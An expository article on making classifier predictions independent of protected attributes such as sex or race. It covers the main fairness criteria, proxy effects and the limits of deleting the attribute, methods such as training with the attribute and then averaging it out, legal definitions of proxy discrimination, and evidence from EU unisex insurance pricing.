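# Making predictions independent of protected features: deletion, constraints and debiased embeddings

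## What it means for a prediction to be independent of a protected feature

A classifier is a rule, learned from past cases, that sorts new cases into classes, such as job applicants to invite and those to turn away. Employers, lenders, schools and courts increasingly use classifiers, and anti-discrimination laws in many countries forbid treating people unfairly because of traits such as sex or race. Since about 2008, computer scientists have tried to build that prohibition into classifiers by making their predictions independent of the trait. But "independent" can mean at least four things, and a method that achieves one may not achieve the others.

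A firm that screens job applications records features X for each applicant, such as years of experience, a test score and a degree. The protected attribute Z (many papers call it the sensitive attribute) is a trait on which the decision should not depend. Here it is sex, with Z = 0 for men and Z = 1 for women. The outcome Y is what the firm wants to predict, say whether a person does the job well (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). The classifier's prediction is Ŷ, and Ŷ = 1 means an invitation to interview. These symbols follow Kilbertus (2021), who warns in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* that Y is the "true" outcome only in the sense that somebody observed and recorded it. If the firm has no performance records and trains on its past hiring decisions instead, Y contains whatever prejudice the past recruiters had.

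Now suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and the classifier invites 50 of the men and 30 of the women.

### Four goals and how they relate

Someone who wants the invitations to be independent of sex could be asking for any of the following.

- Z is not an input. The classifier computes Ŷ from X alone. Leaving Z out and doing nothing more goes by the name of unawareness.
- The prediction is uncorrelated with Z. The average prediction, or the average score behind it, is the same for men and women.
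- The prediction is independent of Z. The whole distribution of predictions is the same for men and women. For yes-or-no decisions this is also called demographic parity, or statistical parity.
- Nobody can recover Z from the model's representation. Many models first turn X into an intermediate list of numbers, a representation R, and then predict from R. Here the demand is that R carry no trace of the applicant's sex.

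If a representation R is independent of the protected feature Z, then any prediction Ŷ computed from R alone is also independent of Z. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) proves this using mutual information, I(A;B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B and is zero exactly when the two are independent. Computing Ŷ from R cannot add information about Z that R lacks, so 0 ≤ I(Z;Ŷ) ≤ I(Z;R) = 0. The guarantee no longer holds if the prediction also uses the original features.

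When R reveals a little about Z, *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) limits the gap between the two selection rates by how well anyone could guess Z from R. A guesser's balanced error is the average of its error rates on men and on women, so a coin toss has a balanced error of 50%. For any decision computed from R, the gap is at most 1 minus twice the lowest balanced error that any guesser can reach, because the decision can itself be used as a guess of Z. If each of the firm's invitations is read as the guess "man" and each refusal as the guess "woman", the guesses are wrong for 50% of the men and 30% of the women. The balanced error is then 40%, and 1 − 2 × 0.40 gives the gap of 20 percentage points. If no guesser can get below 45%, no decision made from R can have a gap above 10 points. A small amount of mutual information also limits the gap, but proving this requires a separate theorem.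 *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) provides one and cautions that the one-line argument above for zero information implies nothing about the gap when the information is small but not zero.

*Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) notes that in many cases, removing all information about the protected attribute leaves nothing useful for the task. For example, if the target Y coincided with the attribute Z, removing all information about Z would also remove all information about Y.

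Independence implies zero correlation, since equal distributions have equal averages. The converse holds when Ŷ is a yes-or-no prediction and there are two groups, because its average is the selection rate. The converse does not generally hold for the score behind the decision. Suppose four men have scores −1, −1, −1 and +3, four women have −3, +1, +1 and +1, and the firm invites everyone above zero. Both groups average 0, so score and sex are uncorrelated, yet the firm invites one man and three women.

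Equal invitation rates do not guarantee zero correlation either. Suppose four men score +3, +3, −1 and −1, four women score +1, +1, −1 and −1, and everyone with a positive score is invited. Two men and two women are invited, but the men's average score is 1 and the women's is 0, so score and gender are correlated. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, train classifiers by limiting the covariance between the protected feature and the score. They remark that this covariance will be close to zero in a large training set whenever the selection rates are equal. That is not true in general, because copying these eight people a million times gives a large training set with the same covariance.

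The first set of eight scores also shows why a claim that Z cannot be recovered must specify the kind of predictor. The best straight-line fit of sex on score is flat, so a linear regression cannot use the score to predict sex. But the rule "guess woman if the score is above zero" is right for six of the eight people. A representation that prevents only linear predictors from recovering Z may therefore still lead to decisions that differ by group.

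Keeping Z out of the inputs doesn't guarantee any of the other three goals, because other features can act as proxies, meaning that they carry information about Z, as a first name does about sex. Each of the other goals can also be met by a program that uses Z. The firm could make its invitations independent of sex by ranking men and women separately and inviting the top 40 of each. Similarly, a program may take Z as an input in order to remove all information about Z from a representation.

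### Formulas for independence and its relaxations

With the vertical bar read as "given that", independence for a yes-or-no decision is

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1).

The firm invites 50% of men and 30% of women, so its invitations are not independent of gender. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Fairness Through Awareness* that, under parity, a person's outcome also gives no information about the person's group. At this firm it does, because women are half of the applicants but 37.5% of those invited.

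Exact equality is rare, so practitioners measure the shortfall, either as a difference (20 percentage points) or as a ratio. The p%-rule uses the ratio. The lower group's rate of positive decisions must be at least p percent of the higher group's:

min{ P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1) / P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0), P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0) / P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1) } ≥ p/100.

The firm's smaller ratio is 0.30/0.50, or 60%, so it fails the 80%-rule. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has supported this threshold. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the agency has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring. With 80 interview slots, the firm would pass by inviting 44 men and 36 women (82%), while full independence would require inviting 40 of each.

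The ratio and the difference between two groups' selection rates can give very different impressions of how serious a shortfall is. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to each of two firms. The first invites 50 men and 30 women, and the second invites 5 men and 3 women. The women's invitation rate is 60% of the men's at both firms, but the gap is 20 percentage points at the first and only 2 at the second. The ratio also depends on which decision counts as positive. The first firm refuses 50 men and 70 women, so the men's refusal rate is 71% of the women's.

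None of this looks at Y. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a condition that does. They require Ŷ to be independent of Z among people with the same true outcome, which they call equalized odds:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this only when y = 1, so people who would do the job well have the same chance of an invitation whatever their sex.

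The firm's predictions can satisfy one kind of independence without the other. Suppose the 50 men and 30 women it invited are exactly those who would do the job well. Equalized odds then holds, since every good worker gets an invitation and nobody else does, but plain independence fails. If the firm instead invites the best 40 from each group, plain independence holds but equalized odds fails. The firm then invites 80% of the good male workers and 100% of the good female workers, along with none of the other men and 14% of the other women.

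No informative prediction can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds when the groups have different shares of good workers. Under equalized odds, good workers are selected at the same rate in both groups, and so are the rest. Each group's overall selection rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by the group's shares of good workers and other workers. If the shares differ, the overall rates can match only when the two rates are equal, which means that the prediction is independent of Y.

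The choice of condition depends largely on how far one trusts Y. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, say an advantage of plain independence is that it needs no reliable record of outcomes. Zafar and colleagues similarly argue that equal selection rates make sense when past decisions were biased, but that equal error rates may be better when one can tell whether those decisions were right. Hardt and colleagues criticize plain independence because they think it neither ensures fairness nor permits a perfect predictor.

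### Treatment and impact

Much of this debate takes its terms from US employment law. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. It includes any decision based explicitly on a protected trait, as well as the deliberate use of a stand-in for the trait, such as a literacy test that officials impose to keep a racial group from voting. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face harms a protected group without justification. Unequal results alone do not prove disparate impact, because business necessity may justify them.

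*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) distinguishes two technical criteria, treatment parity and impact parity. Treatment parity means the model does not take the protected feature Z as an input when it makes decisions. Impact parity means the groups receive positive decisions at equal or nearly equal rates.

Separate names for the technical properties and the legal concepts are useful because neither property settles the legal question. A developer who picks features because they reveal race has treatment parity but may still be guilty of disparate treatment. The two parities can also conflict. Inviting the top 40 of each sex achieves impact parity but gives up treatment parity. Some people object to this, while others think it more honest than reaching the same numbers indirectly. Zafar and colleagues want both parities,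 so they use Z to train the classifier but withhold it when the classifier makes decisions.

### Boundaries, vectors and directions

The methods for achieving these goals are largely geometric. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and selects the applicant if the total is zero or more. If we write an applicant's features as a vector x, which is a list of numbers, and the weights as a vector θ, the weighted sum is the dot product θ·x. For example, if the weights are 0.6 on experience and 0.8 on the test, and the constant is −3, an applicant with values 4 and 2 scores 2.4 + 1.6 − 3 = 1 and gets an interview. An applicant with values 1 and 1 scores −1.6 and does not.

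Applicants who score zero lie on the decision boundary, which is a straight line when there are two features and a flat surface, or hyperplane, when there are more. If θ has length one, as it does here (0.36 + 0.64 = 1), the score is the applicant's signed distance from the boundary, positive for those selected. The covariance of this distance with Z is the decision boundary covariance that Zafar and colleagues constrain. Two standard classifiers, logistic regression and linear support vector machines, both have boundaries like this but differ in how errors are penalized when θ is fitted.

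Words can be vectors too. A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector, learned from the words it appears with. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, mainly studied one that has 300 numbers per word and comes from Google News text. Words with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how similar:

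cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. For vectors of length one it is simply the dot product.

A difference between two word vectors, such as she minus he, is a direction. Let g be a direction of length one. The projection of a word vector w onto g is (w·g)g, the part of w that lies along g. Subtracting it leaves w − (w·g)g, which is at right angles to g. With g = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the projection is (0.6, 0) and the remainder is (0, 0.8). The subtraction sets the component along g to zero and leaves the other coordinates unchanged.

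Bolukbasi and colleagues observe that an embedding contains no applicants or decisions. Of the four goals, therefore, only the one about representations applies to it directly. Its effect on predictions depends on what people later build with it.

### From mined rules to constraints and debiasing

*Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) described the problem to computer scientists in terms of rules that software extracts from databases, such as "applicants of this kind get bad credit". It showed that removing the discriminatory attributes is not enough to prevent discrimination when other background knowledge is available. A longer version, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini), distinguished direct discrimination, where a rule names the protected group, from indirect discrimination, where a rule burdens the group without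 naming it.

They measured discrimination with a ratio. In an invented example, 25% of New Yorkers and 75% of black New Yorkers fall into the bad credit class, so adding race to a rule based on city triples the rate. An analyst decides what multiple is tolerable. The ratio resembles the p%-rule, but they applied it within any subgroup the data could define. Comparing only the overall selection rates for men and women would miss a bank that treats women fairly overall but makes car loans very hard for older women to get.

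"Fairness Through Awareness", by Dwork and colleagues, moved the discussion from rules to classifiers in general. It defined statistical parity up to a tolerance ε, argued that this was not enough, and proposed treating similar people similarly instead. Someone must first supply a measure d of how different two people are for the task at hand. In hiring, for example, the chances of an interview for applicants x and y may then differ by at most d(x, y). This yields parity between two groups only when the groups are already close by that measure. The "awareness" in the title means knowing which people are similar in ways relevant to the task. The paper also attributed some bad selections to ignoring group membership.

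Others kept independence as the target and tried to reach it. In 2013 Zemel and colleagues tried to learn a representation that was independent of the protected attribute but kept as much of the other information as possible. Zafar and colleagues, in work first circulated in 2015 and published in 2017, kept the protected attribute out of the inputs and pushed a correlation toward zero, hoping to get close to independence.

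In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed a gender direction from the representation itself. They adopted the 2008 paper's distinction between direct and indirect, and defined it geometrically. A gender-neutral word shows direct bias when it lies closer to one side of a pair such as "she" and "he". Indirect bias appears in the distances between gender-neutral words. In the Google News embedding, for example, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", though neither sport's name refers to a sex.

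## Why deleting the attribute leaves proxy effects

A firm that wants its hiring model to ignore sex can delete the column that records it and train on the rest. This often falls short because the remaining features may reveal an applicant's sex, and because training without the column changes the weights on those features.

### Other features can encode the attribute

Suppose the other features X determine sex Z exactly, so that Z = g(X), for example because every application includes a title such as Mr or Ms. Then for any rule f(X, Z), even one that rejects all women, the rule h(X) = f(X, g(X)) makes the same decision about every applicant without taking Z as an input.

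Dwork and colleagues use the term redundant encoding for cases where other data contain the same information as a deleted field. They point out that months or years of online activity may do this, so removing "sex" and "interested in" from a Facebook profile would almost surely not hide that someone is gay. The encoding can affect decisions even if nobody knows it is there.

No single feature has to reveal much. Suppose half the applicants are women and the firm records 25 yes-or-no features, each of which matches an applicant's sex 60% of the time. Each one alone is a poor guide, with a correlation of only 0.2. But if the features are independent of one another within each sex, a majority vote is right whenever at least 13 of them match, which has probability

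Σₖ₌₁₃²⁵ C(25, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.85.

With 101 such features, the vote would be right 98% of the time. Real features overlap, so they add less than this. If all 25 were copies of one feature, the vote would be right only 60% of the time.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict the protected attribute from the other features in datasets that fairness researchers often use. They reported the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The AUC was 0.93 for sex in the Adult income data, 0.79 for age in German credit data, 0.69 for race in the Compas data on reoffending and 0.998 for sex in a set of chest X-rays.

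### Deletion changes the weights on the remaining features

Information about sex affects a model's predictions only if it helps to predict Y. Suppose that the outcome follows

Y = a + bX + cZ + e,

where e is noise that is uncorrelated with X and Z. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, minimizes the average squared error. If the firm fits Y on X alone, the slope is Cov(X, Y)/Var(X). Substituting the formula for Y gives

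slope = b + c · Cov(X, Z)/Var(X).

The second term is the omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if sex makes no difference to Y among people with the same X (c = 0), or if X is uncorrelated with sex.

For example, let Y be a supervisor's rating and X a test score, with Z = 1 for women, and suppose that

Y = 10 + 2X − 4Z.

Women receive four points less than men with the same test score. Half of the workers are women, the average test score is 6 for men and 4 for women, and the variance within each group is 1. The group averages lie one point on either side of the overall average of 5, which adds another 1 to the variance, so Var(X) = 2. The covariance of X and Z is ½ · ½ · (4 − 6) = −0.5. Dropping Z therefore raises the slope from 2 to

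2 + (−4)(−0.5)/2 = 3,

and the fitted line is 3 + 3X. A low test score now lowers the predicted rating by more than it should, because people with low scores are more often women.

With Z in the model, the average prediction is 22 for men and 14 for women, a gap of 8. The difference in test scores contributes 4 (2 points of score times a slope of 2), and the penalty on women contributes the other 4. After deletion, the averages are 21 and 15, a gap of 6. The difference in test scores justifies only 4 of that gap, so 2, or half of the penalty, remains.

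How much of the penalty survives depends on how well the other features predict Z. Deleting Z from a linear regression has the same effect as keeping it and replacing everyone's Z with Ẑ, the best linear guess of Z from the other features. Here Ẑ = 1.75 − 0.25X, and 10 + 2X − 4Ẑ is again 3 + 3X. On average, Ẑ is 0.75 for women and 0.25 for men. The difference between these averages, here 0.5, is the share of the penalty that survives. It always equals R², the share of the variance in Z that the other features explain. Deletion therefore removes the whole penalty if R² is zero and none of it if R² is 1, which is redundant encoding.

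Some men lose from this too. A man with a test score of 4 and a woman with a score of 6 both have a rating of 18, but the model without Z predicts 15 for the man, because his score is typical of women, and 21 for the woman.

Deletion can even create a gap. Suppose instead that women receive four points more than men with the same test score, so Y = 10 + 2X + 4Z. Both groups then have an average rating of 22, and a model that includes Z predicts that average for each. Without Z, the slope on X falls from 2 to 1, and the average prediction is 23 for men and 21 for women.

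The effect of deletion also varies on real data. In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020), deleting sex from the Adult data left the ratio of selection rates almost unchanged. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) found that the effect differed in size and direction across four policy problems.

### Training with the attribute to remove its proxy effect

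Since leaving Z out of training causes the bias, one remedy is to put it back. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to include Z in training without letting a person's own Z affect the prediction. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, describe the steps for lawyers. The firm first fits the model with Z included, so that the weights on the other features no longer capture the effect of Z. It then makes predictions with Z set to the population average for everyone.

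In the ratings example the average of Z is 0.5, so the prediction is 10 + 2X − 4(0.5) = 8 + 2X. The slope is back to 2, and the gap is 4, which is the part of the original gap that comes from test scores. Independence would require a gap of zero.

| Method | Prediction | Average for men | Average for women | Gap | Mean squared error, excluding noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use Z | 10 + 2X − 4Z | 22 | 14 | 8 | 0 |
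| Delete Z | 3 + 3X | 21 | 15 | 6 | 2 |
| Fit with Z, then hold it at its average | 8 + 2X | 20 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Independence, using Z | 18 + 2(X − group's average X) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 16 |
| Independence, without Z | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 20 |

The predictions in the fourth row are fully independent of group if test scores have the same distribution around each group's average. The last row's prediction is constant because any line that slopes with X would produce a gap between the groups. The final column measures error against the supervisors' ratings, so if the four-point penalty is prejudice, some of the departure from those ratings is an improvement.

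Pope and Sydnor compare their method with a ban on every contentious variable, such as zip codes and credit scores, and say that their method removes proxy effects while keeping predictive accuracy. The table is consistent with this, since a ban on both sex and test scores would leave only the constant, with an error of 20 instead of 4. Pope and Sydnor illustrate the method with data from a US system that profiles unemployed workers.

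The same idea extends to models that aren't linear. Let μ(x, z) be the average outcome for people with features x and protected attribute z. A model trained without Z estimates

Σ_z μ(x, z) · P(Z = z | X = x),

which weights each group's outcome by the chance that someone with features x belongs to that group. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) replaces those weights with ones that do not depend on x, most naturally the groups' shares of the population:

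Σ_z μ(x, z) · P(Z = z).

*Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2018) also includes the attribute in training and masks it at prediction, and reports improved fairness on several real datasets with a very small loss of accuracy. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2017) explains that training has to include the attribute to show how much of an observed inequality is justifiable, although the final model should not use it.

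Removing the proxy effect does not necessarily reduce the gap between predictions for men and women, however. In the variant where women receive four points more than men with the same score, Pope and Sydnor's method gives 12 + 2X. It predicts 24 for the average man and 20 for the average woman, although both have an average rating of 22. The method also uses X without correcting it, so if the test is unfair to women, that unfairness carries over into the predictions. Prince and Schwarcz cite a related warning from Altenburger and Ho that the technique may be unsuitable when a disparity stems from bias.

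Prince and Schwarcz call the approach promising but list several objections. A firm would have to collect data on the protected attribute and measure how well it predicts. If the attribute turned out to be highly predictive, the firm might be tempted to use it. Measuring people's group membership so explicitly could also be demeaning. Finally, a court might hold that a law requiring the procedure forces firms to discriminate, because the procedure uses group membership to cancel its effects.

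If the other features determine Z exactly and linearly, the regression cannot separate their effects from the effect of Z, so there is no unique "model with Z" to remove anything from. If they nearly determine Z in this way, the estimates become unstable.

### Testing whether the features reveal the attribute

The regression can also test for proxy effects. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) puts the protected attribute back into a pricing model and checks whether the other coefficients change. In the ratings example, the coefficient on the test score falls from 3 to 2, so a third of its original weight came from acting as a proxy for sex.

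This can mislead when features overlap heavily. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of two features that are both identical to the outcome. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, gives each feature a coefficient of 0.5 when both are included, but a coefficient of 1 when it is included alone. Each feature then looks like a proxy for the other, and only knowledge of the subject can determine which one is the proxy.

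Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed a test that needs no access to the firm's model. An auditor trains a classifier to predict Z from the other features and measures its balanced error. As with representations, the higher the balanced error of the best possible classifier, the smaller the largest possible gap in selection rates.

They connect this to the 80%-rule. Let β be the share of women the firm invites, and suppose it breaks the rule at women's expense. The share of men it invites is then at least β/0.8 = 1.25β. Used as guesses of sex, with an invitation meaning "man", the firm's decisions have a balanced error of

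(1 + women's rate − men's rate)/2 ≤ (1 + β − 1.25β)/2 = 1/2 − β/8.

So if a firm invites 30% of women and breaks the 80% rule at their expense, someone could use its features to guess sex with a balanced error of 46.25% or less. If no classifier using those features can get below 47%, the firm cannot break the 80% rule at women's expense while inviting more than 24% of them.

The certificate weakens when selection is rare. A firm that invites 5% of men and 3% of women breaks the rule badly, yet its invitations have a balanced error of 49%, so a best possible error of 47% doesn't rule out this outcome. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes vacuous as β approaches zero. They add that a company could exploit this by interviewing many women it doesn't hire, which lowers the share of women it selects.

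The certificate also depends on the lowest error that any classifier can reach, and an auditor only knows the lowest error found so far. A weak classifier can make a dataset look safe, which is why Feldman and colleagues call a better classifier a more sensitive detector. A high balanced error also doesn't rule out disparate impact in a particular decision rule. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that rules that select almost nobody can have an error near 50% and still have disparate impact.

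A low balanced error shows only that disparate impact is possible. Feldman and colleagues state their theorem in both directions, but the converse requires β to be the share of women whom the auditor's classifier mistakes for men. Under that condition, a firm that invited everyone the classifier labels "man" would break the 80% rule, but a firm's actual model may not select people this way.

### Why deleting the proxies as well is not enough

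A firm that finds proxies may want to delete those too. With the 25 weak features, this achieves little at first, since after ten deletions a majority vote of the remaining 15 is still right 79% of the time. Prince and Schwarcz argue that denying a learning system the obvious proxies leads it to less intuitive ones. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, similarly argues that if the law banned the use of zip codes and attendance at Wellesley, a women's college, training would turn up other features that correlate with race and sex, perhaps slightly less well.

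Checking features one at a time can also miss combinations that act as proxies. Tschantz notes that the language people speak at home predicts whether they are immigrants much better when combined with the country they live in. Speaking Portuguese at home suggests that someone is an immigrant in Norway but not in Portugal.

Deleting features until nothing left predicts Z can work, but it may also remove most of the information that predicts Y. In the ratings example, the test score is the only proxy and the only useful feature, so deleting it raises the squared error from 2 to 20.

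Removing proxies helps in some settings. Ceccon and colleagues simulated prejudiced training data by changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive outcomes to negative ones. They then repeatedly removed the feature most correlated with the protected attribute. The weaker the remaining proxies, the less the changed outcomes widened the gap between the groups' true positive rates.

Feldman and colleagues alter the features instead of deleting them. For each feature, they move both groups to a common distribution while keeping everyone's rank within their own group. In their invented example, women's SAT scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After the change, both groups' scores average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's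 average, so both receive 625.

This repair requires knowing each person's sex. Because it treats features separately, it can leave combinations that reveal sex. If two test scores rise together among men but move in opposite directions among women, equalizing each score's distribution leaves that pattern in place. Feldman and colleagues expect full repair to reduce accuracy, so they also offer a partial repair that moves the values only part of the way.

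### What counts as proxy discrimination

Almost every useful feature has some connection with a protected attribute, so a ban on proxy discrimination needs a narrower definition than "uses a proxy". Tschantz compares definitions of proxy discrimination by the relationships they require. The weakest requires only that a feature can predict the protected attribute. Others also require that the model uses the feature, that the resulting decisions differ by group, or that the model uses the feature because it predicts the attribute. Tschantz considers a charge of proxy discrimination more justified when more of these relationships hold and when they are stronger, but finds no firm cutoff.

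**Statistical dependence.** On the broadest view, any feature that correlates with race is a proxy for race. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* (2025) gives a stricter, logical definition, in which one variable is a proxy for another if, in some context, knowing the first lets one infer the second. Tschantz objects that defining proxies by association alone is too broad. The gene variant behind sickle cell anemia is associated with race, but a model that uses a test for the variant to predict the disease is hardly using the test as a proxy for race.

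Prince and Schwarcz count a neutral practice that harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if it is useful "at least in part" because it harms that group. They imagine a life insurer whose model leads it to charge more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA gene variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the model included each person's genetic risk, so it is a proxy for genetic information. Adding race to the model instead would not make membership any less predictive, so membership is not a proxy for race, even though the higher prices fall mostly on African Americans.

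Hellman thinks this misses some cases. A lender's model may rely on zip codes and so exclude many Black and Latino borrowers without anyone intending it. Zip codes also reflect wealth and income, so they would still predict repayment among people of the same race. On Hellman's reading of Prince and Schwarcz, they are therefore not a proxy for race. But that reading requires the predictive power to come *only* from the link with race. Under the wording "at least in part", zip codes could still count as a proxy, as would the test score in the ratings example, because a third of its weight comes from sex.

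In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) look inside the model for a step in the computation whose result is strongly associated with the protected attribute and causally affects the output. In their example, a bank knows applicants' zip codes, which reveal their race, and their level of interest in a loan, which is unrelated to race. The bank approves keen applicants from white areas and refuses keen applicants from black areas. To hide this, it does the reverse with applicants who show little interest and probably would not accept a loan anyway. If half of each group is keen, approval rates are equal and the decisions are statistically independent of race, so comparing the rates would not reveal that race determines how the bank treats every applicant.

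To count a step as a proxy, Datta and colleagues require that the step and the attribute predict each other. They argue that with enough features, one can expect the inputs as a whole to predict any protected class, so a one-way standard would rule out most learned models. They leave people to judge whether a given use of a proxy is acceptable.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapt this to linear regression. For a model with coefficients β, they examine every component P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, where each α is between 0 and 1. A component's association is its squared correlation with Z, and its influence is Var(P)/Var(Ŷ). The model uses a proxy if some component reaches chosen thresholds for both. Any gap between the groups' average predictions counts as proxy use at some threshold, but closing the gap does not remove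 the proxy. If a police force arbitrarily lowers the risk scores of some members of one race until the racial averages match, the other members of that race still have their scores from the original model.

This definition can disagree with the one based on omitted variables. The component 3X in the model 3 + 3X and the component 2X in Pope and Sydnor's model, 8 + 2X, both have an association of 0.5 with sex and an influence of 1. Yeom and colleagues' measures therefore treat the two models alike, although only the first gives the test score extra weight because of sex. An analyst can exempt a feature whose use is justified, but that would clear both models.

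The test for discrimination in US constitutional law is intent. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs. At the time, almost all veterans were men. The Court held that the law discriminated by sex only if the legislature had adopted the preference because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. Hellman observes that by this standard a learned model almost never contains a proxy, because its developers rarely design it to find one.

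Hellman describes another approach, in which a feature is a proxy if past injustice explains its link to the group. This covers the zip codes but probably not the Facebook group. Hellman concludes that all these accounts describe real uses of the word "proxy" and that examples alone cannot decide between them. The important question is when the law or morality should treat using the feature like using the protected attribute. The answer depends on whether discrimination is about a decision-maker's reasons or the causes of the decision, and on why the attribute is protected.

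Hellman thinks that causes matter, and that traits such as race and sex are protected because treating people differently on the basis of them tends to demean. Rejecting Wellesley graduates sends much the same message as rejecting women, so attending Wellesley is a proxy for sex. Zip codes in lending are a harder case, because their history ties them to race. Tschantz is more skeptical that any definition will work as a rule, because a precise ban would either adopt an artificially narrow idea of proxy discrimination or prohibit almost all classification.

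### The case for unawareness

Unawareness does guarantee that people with the same recorded features get the same prediction. In the ratings example, a model with Z predicts four points less for a woman than for a man with the same test score, and deleting Z removes that gap. Using Z to make predictions independent of sex reverses the gap. A woman with a score of 5 then gets a prediction of 20 and a man with the same score gets 16, which he may reasonably resent. Unawareness is also easy to verify, because an outsider needs only the list of inputs and nobody has to disclose their sex.

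A more principled defence is that fairness depends on how a decision is made as well as on its results. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a survey, cites Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues among the sources for the definition of unawareness. In their work on fair process, they propose judging a classifier by whether people think it fair to use its features. The answer may depend on what people know, so they ask about a feature before its effects are known, then if it makes predictions more accurate, and then if it widens the disparity between groups. The survey lists three matching procedural measures, called feature-apriori, feature-accuracy and feature-disparity fairness.

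Judging which features are fair to use can exclude more than the protected attribute, since people may also object to others, such as an applicant's parents' occupations, whether or not they correlate with sex. But judgments about features don't depend on their weights. The models 3 + 3X and 8 + 2X both use only the test score X, so anyone who thinks it fair to use the score would have to approve of both.

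Critics such as Feldman and colleagues reply that it makes no functional difference whether an employer uses the protected attribute or proxies with the same effect. They take this to be the core message of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the Supreme Court case that established disparate impact.

According to Tschantz, the legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole think one reason to forbid even accurate discrimination is that overtly using race or sex reinforces negative attitudes. They think a proxy that nobody has noticed does not do this, so they hesitate to condemn it while it stays hidden. They concede that this position is unstable, because someone will eventually discover why the proxy works. A firm that fits its model with Z, even just to check for proxy effects, makes that discovery itself.

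## What happened when the attribute was removed in lending, insurance, medicine and hiring

Most evidence on deletion comes from researchers who fit the same model twice, once with the protected attribute and once without it. In a few cases, a court or settlement forced the removal of the attribute from a system in use, so researchers can compare the system's outputs before and after.

### Insurance prices after the EU stopped insurers from using sex

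In March 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled on a complaint from Test-Achats, a Belgian consumers' association, about insurers charging men and women different prices. According to EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, insurers may not use sex to calculate an individual's premiums or benefits in any contract made after 21 December 2012.

*‘Equality’ in insurance pricing* (2013) is by Oxera, an economics consultancy that had written reports on the subject for insurers' associations. It compared quotes from price comparison websites in early and late December 2012, just before and just after the ban on pricing by sex. For each product, Oxera described one fairly typical customer and recorded the three most competitive quotes. The new prices were mostly between the old prices for men and women. Young women paid more for car insurance in every country studied, and in the UK the price for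 young men fell by more than the price for young women rose. Term life insurance had been cheaper for women because they live longer. Its new price was generally much closer to the old male price, since most customers are men. In the UK it was slightly above the old male price, though Oxera notes that other costs, such as interest rates, may have changed in the same weeks.

These quotes show that the insurers complied. But they cannot reveal proxy effects, because each quote is for a single typical customer, and proxy effects appear only when men's and women's details differ, for example because men tend to drive more powerful cars.

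Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, looked for that effect in about 36,000 liability contracts that a German car insurer held in 2011. They fitted the premiums to the insurer's rating factors, such as age, mileage, region and engine power, and compared three sets of predicted premiums. The first came from a model that used sex, the second from a model fitted without it, and the third from Pope and Sydnor's method, which fits the model with sex and then averages over it.

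With sex in the model, women aged 21 to 25 paid €129 less than men with the same characteristics. Between 26 and 65 the difference was at most about €10 in either direction, and women aged 71 to 75 paid €37 more. For the middle age groups, deleting sex from the model gave almost the same premiums as Pope and Sydnor's method, so proxy effects were negligible. Proxy effects were larger for young and old drivers, and largest for young women, who would have kept part of their discount through the other factors.

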